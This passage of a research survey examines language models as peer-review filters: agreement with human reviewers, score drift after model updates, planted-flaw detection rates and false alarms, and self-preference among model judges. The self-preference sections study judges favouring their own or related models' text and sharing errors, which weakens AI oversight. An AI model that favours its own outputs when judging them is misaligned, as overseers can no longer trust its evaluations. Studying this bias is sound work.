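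Guo avoided the circularity by testing models on ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference made its decisions. For each paper, Guo set one human reviewer aside and checked whether that reviewer or the model better matched the average of the other two. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's rankings correlated 0.44 with that average, compared with 0.23 for the reviewer set aside. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.31 and GPT-6 Astra 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the human. The samples are small, and all three differences could just about be due to chance. But since even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.5, these models seem to rank ordinary submissions at least as well as one more human reviewer would. ICLR is due to announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has already registered tests of the models' rankings against those decisions.

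The models did worse at recognising exceptional work. Guo gave them 24 papers that had won awards at major conferences and left out any that a model recognised. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 mean accept, GPT-6 Astra gave 18 of 20 papers a 1 or 2. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 16 of 20, Claude Opus 5.5 for 7 of 12, and Gemini 4 Argon for 6 of 16. Of the 12 papers that all four models reviewed, the same 6 got a 1 or 2 from every model. A filter that required at least a 3 would have rejected those 6 even with a second opinion from another of these models.

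Ranking papers instead of using a pass mark would solve only part of the problem. Gemini 4 Argon placed the median award paper at the 77th percentile and the median ordinary submission at the 58th. The two GPT models placed both groups almost equally high, so a ranking based on their scores would give award-winning work hardly any advantage. Awards also reflect human taste, and 24 papers is a small sample, but this is the most direct evidence here that a filter can hide good results.

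Models also differ widely in how high they score papers. Li and colleagues compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B scored NeurIPS 2022 papers 2.43 points higher than people did, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), three of six AI reviewers rated at least 96% of 150 papers as weak accept or better. By comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. An operator therefore can't use a pass mark set for one model with another.

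### Whether a model repeats its own score

Some disagreement with human reviewers arises because models give the same paper different scores when they review it again. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports an experiment by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, who had models review each of 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for a percentage in the low thirties.

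The 56.5% figure is the share of papers that received the same score in all ten runs, which is a strict test. If each run had the same chance of departing from a paper's usual score, 56.5% would imply a chance of only about 6% per run. Most changes were also small, and every model's scores stayed within one point on at least 91.5% of the papers. Random variation would therefore mostly affect papers close to the pass mark, and averaging several runs, as Verma's team did, would reduce that variation.

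High repeatability can also be a bad sign, because a filter that rejects everything is perfectly consistent. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, used models to grade the agents' submissions four times each. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on the later decisions, GPT-6-Astra's runs agreed perfectly partly because it had passed no submissions.

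### What happens when the model changes

Replacing a model with a newer version from the same developer can move far more papers between accept and reject than running the same model again. Guo gave 183 randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5.5, released in September. The older version put 62% of the papers on the accept side and the newer one 10%. On 60 of the submissions, the accept share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. When Guo ran each of these four models a second time on about two dozen papers, between one and five papers changed sides for each model.

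An operator who kept the old pass mark after such an update would discard most of the papers the filter used to let through. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions didn't help. Opus 4.6 still accepted 92% of a smaller sample, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

To find out why, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews and had each version score both sets of criticisms. Replacing Opus 4.6's criticisms with Opus 5.5's lowered the accept share by an average of 35 percentage points across the two scorers. When another model rewrote the criticisms in neutral language and GPT-6.1 Sol scored them, the share still fell by 24 points, so tone does not explain the whole difference.

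The newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of these against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older version's. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to have become harsher by finding more real faults rather than by inventing them. It rejects almost everything, perhaps because almost any paper has many faults.

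The two versions differed less in their rankings than in their scores. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. If each version passed its top 30%, about 12 of the 17 papers would be the same. Passing a fixed share would keep the number of papers that experts read constant, but an update would still replace more than a quarter of those papers.

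Published comparisons also go out of date quickly as new model versions come out. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that Claude scores rejected and poster papers much as humans do, but they tested Opus 4.6, and the result may not hold for Opus 5.5. Testing newer models on papers with public decisions is also a problem, because a model may already know the papers and remember whether they were accepted. From titles alone, Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27 decided papers and was right every time (Guo).

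### Which parts of a paper the criticisms concern

Model and human reviewers also find weaknesses in different parts of a paper. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) traced each reported weakness to the section it came from. Four recent models drew on the appendix for 62% of the weaknesses they found in 200 ICLR 2027 submissions, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2020 to 2023. The share for the older GPT-5 stayed below 30% on a set of recent conference papers, so newer models seem to draw on the appendix more.

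The 62% includes any weakness based at least partly on the appendix. Weaknesses based on the appendix alone made up 14% of the models' total and 4% of the humans', a clear but much smaller difference. The two groups of papers also came from different years, and the papers the models reviewed had longer appendices because of how Ghosh and colleagues selected them.

The value of this attention depends on what the models find, which Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure. In one of their examples, a model noticed that a weight in an equation didn't match the value in the appendix. That could be a typo, or it could mean the experiment didn't test the method described. Human reviewers seldom read that far, so a model that becomes more useful by catching such errors will agree with them less. But a filter could misuse such an observation by counting a small mismatch as heavily as a failure of the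 main argument.

Models and people also differ in what they criticize. Li and colleagues found that nearly all of their 12 models criticized unclear writing less than people did, and that several criticized reproducibility more. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that requests for comparisons with existing methods were more common in model reviews, and concerns about computing costs were more common in human reviews.

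Human reviews may be becoming less independent of language models. Ghosh and colleagues found that in posted ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses involving the appendix rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. They suspect that reviewers are using models to find weaknesses, but acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove it. If they are right, a study that compares a model with recent human reviews is partly comparing it with other models, and will overstate how well the model agrees with people.

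### Whether model reviews are better than human ones

Some researchers have compared the quality of model and human reviews rather than their agreement. The strongest claim for models comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on drafts before submission. In a survey, 88% of 74 authors rated the human review they had received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts. GPT-5.5 then compared the paired reviews blind, and former journal editors did the same for a sample. The model's reviews won on every criterion. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

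A model judge may prefer model-written text, so King and Worthington chose a judge from a different model family and tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the model's style. The editors' verdicts also make it unlikely that this bias explains the whole result.

King and Worthington's evidence supports using models to advise authors more strongly than it supports using them as filters. rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and tells them not to concentrate on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard. A model that can list dozens of sound points in a few minutes is well suited to that task. Deciding which papers deserve an expert's time requires weighing those points against each other, and the scores discussed above suggest that models are less reliable at this.

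King and Worthington's finding on accuracy also seems to conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, whose three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. King and Worthington's newer model and their method may each explain some of the difference. They checked claims against the manuscript, which shows whether a reviewer misread it. That check wouldn't necessarily show that a reviewer had demanded something nobody in the field provides, because recognising this takes a specialist.

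Comparisons at medical journals give mixed results. King and Worthington summarise two. On 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from models. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because an editor can rate a polite, well-organised review highly even if it contains fewer distinct points.

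In Alahdab, Franco and colleagues' *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, an editor also preferred the models' reviews to human reviews on several criteria. The models' reviews averaged 4.1 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, for example, compared with 2.7 for human reviews. But the results are preliminary and come from one editor and only five submissions to BMJ, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old.

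Baumann and colleagues argue that current systems should not write reviews. They would consider an automated system only if it preserves the variety of human opinion and authors cannot raise its scores without improving the science. They found that current systems fail the second condition because cosmetic rewriting alone can raise a paper's score. This matters more for a filter than for an adviser, since a filter rewards authors for a high score.

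Part of their evidence on variety comes from an experiment with 60 ICLR papers. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two human reviews. The measure can't fully separate what a reviewer thinks from how the reviewer writes, but the gap widened when the team compared only the weaknesses and questions. The matched criticisms of Kim and colleagues also suggest that AI reviews are more alike than human ones, and they depend less on writing style.

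Baumann and colleagues also report that AI scores had a correlation of 0.15 with human scores and 0.49 with each other. The correlation between two single human reviewers at ICLR 2027 was also only about 0.15. The higher correlation among AI scores could mean that models share a bias, or just that their scores are less noisy than people's. If all the scores reflected the same quality, each with independent noise, the correlation between a model's scores and a human's should be about √(0.15 × 0.49), or 0.27. The observed 0.15 is lower, as it would be if models shared preferences that people lack, but with 60 papers the difference could easily be due to chance.

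Loss of variety is an argument against automated review mainly when every reviewer on a panel is a model. Kim and colleagues found that replacing one human reviewer with a model left a panel's variety almost unchanged, but that models on the same panel repeated each other. So King and Worthington could be right that a model's review of a paper is usually better than a human's, and Baumann and colleagues could also be right that switching everyone to models would do harm. King and Worthington compared reviews in pairs and didn't measure the collective effect of a full switch. When a filter rejects a paper, only models have reviewed it, so there is no human review to add a different view.

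### Flaws that neither humans nor models report

Agreement with human reviewers doesn't show that a model is correct. Voss reports that the company GPTZero found more than 50 hallucinated claims that several human reviewers had missed in ICLR 2026 submissions. A model that also missed them would have agreed with the reviewers on those claims.

Expert ratings, such as those by Kim and colleagues, can show that a model and a human are both wrong about a criticism they reported, but they can't reveal a flaw that no reviewer reported, because there is no criticism to rate.

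The overlap figures give a rough idea of how many criticisms go unreported. A second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first one's criticisms. If reviewers noticed things independently, each would raise about 26% of all the criticisms that a competent reviewer could make of a paper. Three reviewers together would then leave 0.742³, or about 41%, unmentioned. If some problems are harder to notice than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument suggests, the unmentioned share is larger. It could be smaller if editors chose reviewers whose expertise didn't overlap. Many of the missing criticisms would be minor or matters of opinion, and we can't tell from these figures how many are serious errors. To count those, researchers need papers with known flaws, such as planted ones.

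## How many flaws model reviewers find when the flaws are known

### How a planted-flaw test works

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used planted flaws to test twelve review systems.

The test used 30 papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. All had appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could find errors by recalling the original. The researchers kept one clean copy of each paper and made three flawed ones. Each flawed copy contained four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the description of a cited work, and one of a general kind, such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Each kind of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

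A language model wrote each error as a single change to the paper's source file, and a program checked that the edited paper still compiled. One paper reported that a new method cut a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes, a speed-up of about 200 times. The planted error changed 4 minutes to 6, which doesn't fit the other two numbers. In another paper, the error changed the number of dwarf galaxies studied from 14 to 140 in the abstract. A careful reader can find both errors without outside knowledge.

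Three models from different developers compared the systems' reviews with the list of planted errors and voted on which errors each review reported. A member of the team repeated 132 of these decisions for one paper without seeing the votes, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models counted an error as reported and the human did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

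The clean copies give a less direct measure of false alarms. A paper with no planted error may still contain real errors, so someone has to judge whether each criticism of it is correct.

### The first tests

For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error. GPT-4 had nine attempts at each paper and found the error at least once in seven of them. In a pilot, it gave more useful answers when asked to look for errors than when asked to write a review. The six papers it failed on each stated a false claim without a complete proof, so the model had no faulty step to catch and needed outside knowledge to see that the claim was wrong. Liu and Shah considered seven out of 13 comparable to the performance of human reviewers in earlier experiments, but those reviewers had read different papers.

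In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested models on SPOT, a collection of 91 real errors in 83 papers, all acknowledged by the papers' authors. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors overall, and only one other model found more than 6%. With four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors.

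Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors on a larger scale. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages of machine-learning papers to undermine a main claim, producing 713 flawed papers. Five models then looked for the errors, and each could name up to ten suspicious passages per paper. GPT-5 found the most errors, 39.1%, but its top-ranked passage contained the error only 9.0% of the time.

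These rates are low partly because the team kept only errors that were hard to find. The model that wrote each error searched for it in a fresh session, and the team discarded any error the model found. After this and other checks, 32% of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's remained.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) also had to make the test harder, because the models too easily found the first set of errors, planted in ten psychology papers. Litvak then wrote subtler ones, often by deleting information that a reader would need. Of the final 100 errors, the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst, a commercial review tool, found 30. Litvak cites a similar study by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, in which the best system found 71.6% of planted errors across eight subject areas. The experimenters chose the difficulty in all these tests, so a detection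 rate of 39% or 71% means little without a description of the errors used.

### Why detection rates range from 12% to 81%

The results of two recent studies seem to conflict on how well models find flaws. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026, and two models asked for an ordinary review found 12.1% of them. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors in machine-learning papers when given detailed instructions.

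The choice of model explains much of the gap. Alharbi used Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two older models that anyone can download and run. The same Qwen model had found only 0.4% of the errors in SPOT. But a newer commercial model can do just as badly. When Zubeldia's team used a one-sentence prompt to ask three leading models for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst. It found about 12% of the flaws in astrophysics and 11% in machine learning, 49 and 53 percentage points below the best model in each field.

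Instructions matter almost as much. The table shows the share of planted errors that each model found with the one-sentence request, with a 471-word prompt that named the kinds of error to look for, and with full instructions of nearly 6,000 words. The last two rows are for Claude Code, an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.7 and can run programs, open files and download papers.

| Reviewer and field | One sentence | 471 words | Full instructions |
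|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, astrophysics | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
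| Claude Code, machine learning | 34.4% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model what to look for, and the longer instructions usually added less. Alharbi found a similar effect after adding one sentence that told the models to check the abstract against the results and the text against the figures. Detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2% of the errors. An operator who asks for an ordinary review therefore gets a much weaker check than the model could provide. But the prompts in the table had an advantage because they named the kinds of error that the team had planted. They might help less with kinds of flaws that nobody thought to list.

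Tools helped only when the instructions led the agent to use them. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code just read the paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the astrophysics papers. It found 91% of the numerical errors in those papers, compared with 79% for the model without tools, and 71% of the mathematical errors, compared with 55%. In the machine learning papers, which had less to calculate, tools made no significant difference.

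Even with full instructions, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper to check what it said. The team's own system, Skepthical, always does this. In astrophysics it found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system in the main comparison found more than 27%. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models already knew more of that literature. Overall, Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning, not significantly more than GPT-5.5 found with the 471-word prompt.

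Despite being trained on about 79,000 human conference reviews, the small model OpenReviewer-8B found less than 2% of the errors in either field.

Scoring rules also differ between studies, as results for Gemini 3.1 Pro illustrate. The model found 12% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence request and 42 of Litvak's 100 errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested it on only 29 errors from SPOT, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science papers, and it found 55.2%. Google's tool runs on the same model but divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones. It found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%).

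Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the best result originally reported on SPOT, 21.1%. That figure covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images, and was scored more strictly, so the comparison exaggerates the progress since 2025. The evidence that the tool outperforms a single request to Gemini is stronger, because both were tested on the same errors and scored the same way.

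The earlier worked examples assumed that each reviewer misses 20% of flaws. In the main comparison by Zubeldia's team, only GPT-5.5 with full instructions did that well, and only on machine learning papers. It missed 39% of flaws in astrophysics papers.

### Which flaws the models miss

The next table gives average detection rates by kind and severity of error for the systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' main comparison, excluding two small models that found almost no errors.

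| Kind of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Citation errors were by far the hardest to find. In astrophysics, the systems missed three-quarters of even the blatant ones, which reverse the conclusion of the cited work or attribute an unrelated topic to it. A reader who doesn't already know the cited work can't detect such an error from the paper alone.

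The systems found subtle general errors more often than clear ones because the subtle ones were mostly typos and similar slips. The clear errors included methods that didn't match the results and references to evidence the paper never presented. These matter far more for filtering than typos do, and the systems missed more than half of them.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) measured severity by how close an error was to a paper's main claims. They had a model map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. They then planted contradictions at different points in the network and counted the steps from each one to the nearest main claim. Across 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers, every review system tended to find fewer of those further from the main claims. The team's own system found over 70% of the contradictions in the main claims.

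That is encouraging for filters, since errors in main claims do the most damage. But a paper usually repeats its main claims in the abstract, results and conclusion, so an error in one place contradicts the others. A false assumption made throughout the paper would not create such a contradiction.

Models also miss errors that do conflict with the rest of the paper. Alharbi created some errors by reversing a trend, for example by changing "accuracy improves" to "accuracy gets worse", while the tables still showed the improvement. Neither model found any of these. Including the figures made both models worse at finding errors under the ordinary prompt. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

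*ProReviewer* (2026) tests whether model reviewers find reasoning errors, using 115 papers from a dataset by Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych. Each paper contained one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system found 27% of the errors, while three others that ran on a much larger model found between 15% and 21%. The best system also identified some errors in its working notes but left them out of the final review, so anyone using its reviews as a filter might do better to check the notes as well.

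Model reviewers are also weak at noticing omissions. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that no system found were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the researchers ran many analyses and published only the successful ones. Litvak thinks a careful human reviewer would ask about this, but no system did.

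### How many reported flaws are real

Zubeldia's team measured false alarms as a share of all the flaws a system reported on clean copies. In astrophysics, every system in the main comparison stayed below 9%, apart from the two small models. In machine learning, six of nine systems stayed below 10%, and the other three, the leading models with full instructions, ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

Better detection sometimes came with more false alarms. In astrophysics, the three models had false-alarm rates of 17% to 27% with the 471-word prompt, compared with 3% to 6% with the full instructions. GPT-5.5 found more errors with the shorter prompt, but an operator would have had to check many more mistaken criticisms. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of GPT-5.5's 512 comments on the ten psychology papers were correct.

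Even when few of a reviewer's criticisms are false, many papers can receive at least one false criticism. With full instructions, GPT-5.5 reported 69 flaws in the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and nine were false. If those nine were distributed randomly among the papers, about seven of the 15 would have at least one. A filter that rejected any paper with a reported flaw could then reject nearly half of them for errors that don't exist.

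The false-alarm figures are less reliable than the detection rates. The models judging the general criticisms often disagreed, and no human checked their verdicts. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical criticisms, which accounted for half of the false alarms. This may have favored Skepthical, whose false-alarm rates were only 2.8% and 4.0%.

*To Err Is Human* (2025), by Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, describes a checker built from GPT-5, with a second pass to remove false alarms. The checker was run on 2,500 papers published at ICLR, at NeurIPS or in the journal *TMLR*. It reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Members of the research team examined all 316 errors reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. Each of those 60 papers contained at least one error that the checker had labelled potentially substantive,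 so they were not a random sample of the 2,500.

The checker classified 54% of the errors it reported as being in mathematics or formulas, 31% in the text, 9% in tables or figures, and 5% in cross-references. One paper described a dataset of about 300,000 sentence pairs as having 30 million. In another, a proof wrongly concluded that two networks had the same nodes because their combined outputs matched. Most errors were less serious than these. The human checkers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed errors potentially substantive, meaning they might affect a result or mislead a reader. The checker gave that label to 76, including 62 of the 86.

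To estimate how many errors the checker missed, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. If that rate and the 83.2% both hold for all 2,500 papers, each published paper contains about 6.5 errors of this kind (4.7 × 0.832 / 0.60), of which the checker missed about 2.6.

If so, a filter can't sensibly reject papers just for containing an error, because almost nothing would pass. It has to distinguish serious errors from minor ones, and tests that only count detections don't measure that ability. The finding also casts doubt on SPOT's precision scores. Son and colleagues counted every criticism outside their list of errors as false, which gave o3 a precision of 6.1%. If published papers usually contain several errors, some of those criticisms were probably correct.

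### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A planted-flaw test gives a true miss rate only for the flaws it contains. That rate applies to ordinary papers only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones.

Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their planted contradictions. The readers judged that 34% didn't follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences and that 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A reviewer could notice such errors without understanding the science, because the text reads strangely.

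The team then ran the same review system on papers withdrawn from arXiv because of real errors. The system identified the stated error in only 16% of them, or 26% when a similar criticism also counted. Part of the drop from the 70% for main-claim contradictions may be due to subject matter, since most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics and the team had designed the system for machine learning. Vague withdrawal notes may also have lowered the score. One note mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9, and a review that questioned Lemma 9 received no credit under the stricter rule.

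Jayaram and colleagues' result of 89.7% shows that real errors aren't always harder to find than planted ones. But SPOT contains only errors that someone had already found and the papers' authors had admitted, and these may be easier to find than undiscovered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer than SPOT, so it may have seen some of the corrections in training. Planting errors avoids both problems, but it can test only the kinds of error that the experimenters, or their models, think of.

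The share of errors a model finds also depends on the mix of errors. Zubeldia's team planted almost equal numbers of four kinds of error, and GPT-5.5 with full instructions found 61% of those in astrophysics. If half of the errors in real papers were citation errors and the other three kinds shared the rest equally, the same model would find only about 47%. Litvak points out that nobody knows the real mix. One could estimate it by counting the errors that models find in ordinary papers and correcting for their miss rate on each kind, except for kinds that no model ever finds, because their count is zero however common they are.

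These tests also focus on errors that an experimenter can create by changing a few passages. Zubeldia and colleagues exclude missing controls, inadequate experiments and doubts about a study's importance, because such judgments seldom have an agreed answer. A low miss rate on their test therefore doesn't show that a model would notice when an experiment cannot answer the question it was designed for.

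### Flaws written by a related model

In most of these studies a language model helped to write the errors, which could distort the results in either direction. A reviewer from the same model family might detect the altered text by its style, or might miss the error for the same reason the writing model rated it subtle.

Xi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how well models find their own errors, because two of their five reviewers, GPT-5 and Gemini, also wrote the errors. All five reviewers found a smaller share of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's. For the three models from other developers, the share found of GPT-5's errors was 62% to 74% of the share found of Gemini's. For GPT-5, this ratio was 70% (30.9% of its own errors and 44.0% of Gemini's), so it had no unusual difficulty with its own. For Gemini, it was 58% (13.6% of GPT-5's errors and 23.4% of its own). This is slightly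 lower than for the other models, which suggests that Gemini was, if anything, relatively good at finding its own errors.

Neither result suggests a shared blind spot, even though the team had already removed the errors that each writing model found in a first search. However, that search used the source file and stricter scoring, while the later one used the finished PDF, so the later search could succeed for reasons unrelated to model family. It is also unclear why GPT-5's errors were harder to find. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, or it may have found more of the easy ones in the first search, which were then removed.

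The other studies can't separate the influence of the model that wrote the errors from other causes. Zubeldia's team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the machine-learning ones, so both the model and the field changed. The team did find that the models judging detections were no more generous to reviewers from their own family. In Alharbi's study, Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged the reviews. It found more errors than Qwen under the ordinary prompt, but that could reflect greater ability, familiarity with its own errors or lenient judging. Alharbi's check of 63 judgments found 92.1% agreement, which makes lenient judging less likely.

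Planted errors also differ from a model's ordinary mistakes because the model makes them on purpose. GPT-5 could describe each error it planted and explain why it was wrong. The worry about related reviewers is about errors the writing model didn't recognise, so testing it requires papers that model was trying to get right.

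## Whether model reviewers favour work written by similar models

A judge is a model that grades or compares texts. It shows self-preference if it favours its own text over equally good text from other sources. Studies of self-preference use writing models' genuine attempts at a task.

### Self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote them. All three favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

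The team had no human ratings of the summaries, so it couldn't tell whether a particular model was right to favour its own. But differences in quality can't explain the whole pattern. If GPT-4's summaries were better than GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, accurate judges would choose GPT-4's 70% of the time and GPT-3.5's 30% of the time. The rates at which the two models chose their own work would then add up to 100%. For every pair of models, the two rates added up to more than 100%, so at least one model in each pair was overrating its own work.

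GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After extra training on this task, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and models that recognised their own text better also favoured it more. In one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring another source's summary when it was labelled as their own.

The effect also appears without labels. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the writers' identities offers little protection.

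### Style, shared errors or quality

Suppose a model reviewer gives a related model's paper an 8 while outside reviewers give it a 6. The reviewer may favour writing whose sentences and structure resemble its own. Both models may be wrong about the same thing, so the reviewer accepts a false claim in the paper. Or the paper may deserve its 8 because it is better written and argued than the outside reviewers recognised.

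These explanations have different consequences for a filter. If reviewers prefer a familiar style, model-written papers take places from equally good human papers, and an operator might reduce this by rewriting every paper in one style before review. If reviewers share false beliefs with the models that wrote the papers, they let flawed findings through, and rewriting wouldn't help. If the model-written papers deserve their scores, the filter is working correctly.

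In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematical, factual and programming questions with known answers, so they could check whether a model that preferred its own answer was right to do so. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models. On mathematics questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

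Both figures can be true because the model was rarely the one in error. It failed on most of the cases that needed a check, but an operator who looked only at the 97% would consider it an excellent judge. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object that a model which gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. They therefore compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's equally wrong answer to the same question. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, the judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

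On a set of everyday requests, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models had no self-preference left, while larger versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters kept 5, 9 and 12 percentage points. These results cover only one series of models on one dataset, but they give no reason to expect the bias to disappear in more capable judges.

This correction is less reassuring for a filter, because a judge can accept another model's wrong answers as readily as its own, and so let them through without favouring itself. If both models make the same mistake, the correction also removes that error from the measured self-preference, though shared errors are the ones that matter most for a filter.

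### Preference for the same family

A filter will review work by a related model more often than work by an identical one. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested the case of related models with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own text.

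Awuni and colleagues measured bias by taking one model family's answers at a time and comparing how much support each judge gave them. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, for example, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The more obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, is misleading because a strong family deserves more support. It made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair.

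Better answers probably don't explain the effect, because it did not shrink when the team accounted for human verdicts on a subset of the answers. That check was rough, since the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Familiarity explains more of the effect. Judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per token, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. But a sentence can be predictable because of its phrasing or because the judge would have made the same claim, so this measure can't separate familiar style from shared false belief.

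Results from other tasks are mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* also found a preference for answers from the judge's own model family, but the calculation included the judge's own answer, so the preference may have come from that answer alone. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used leading models as judges and found no strong tendency for them to grade their own families more leniently.

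### What CAPA measures

Family is a crude measure of similarity, because models from different developers can make the same mistakes. CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, measures similarity from the models' answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define it for multiple-choice questions as:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

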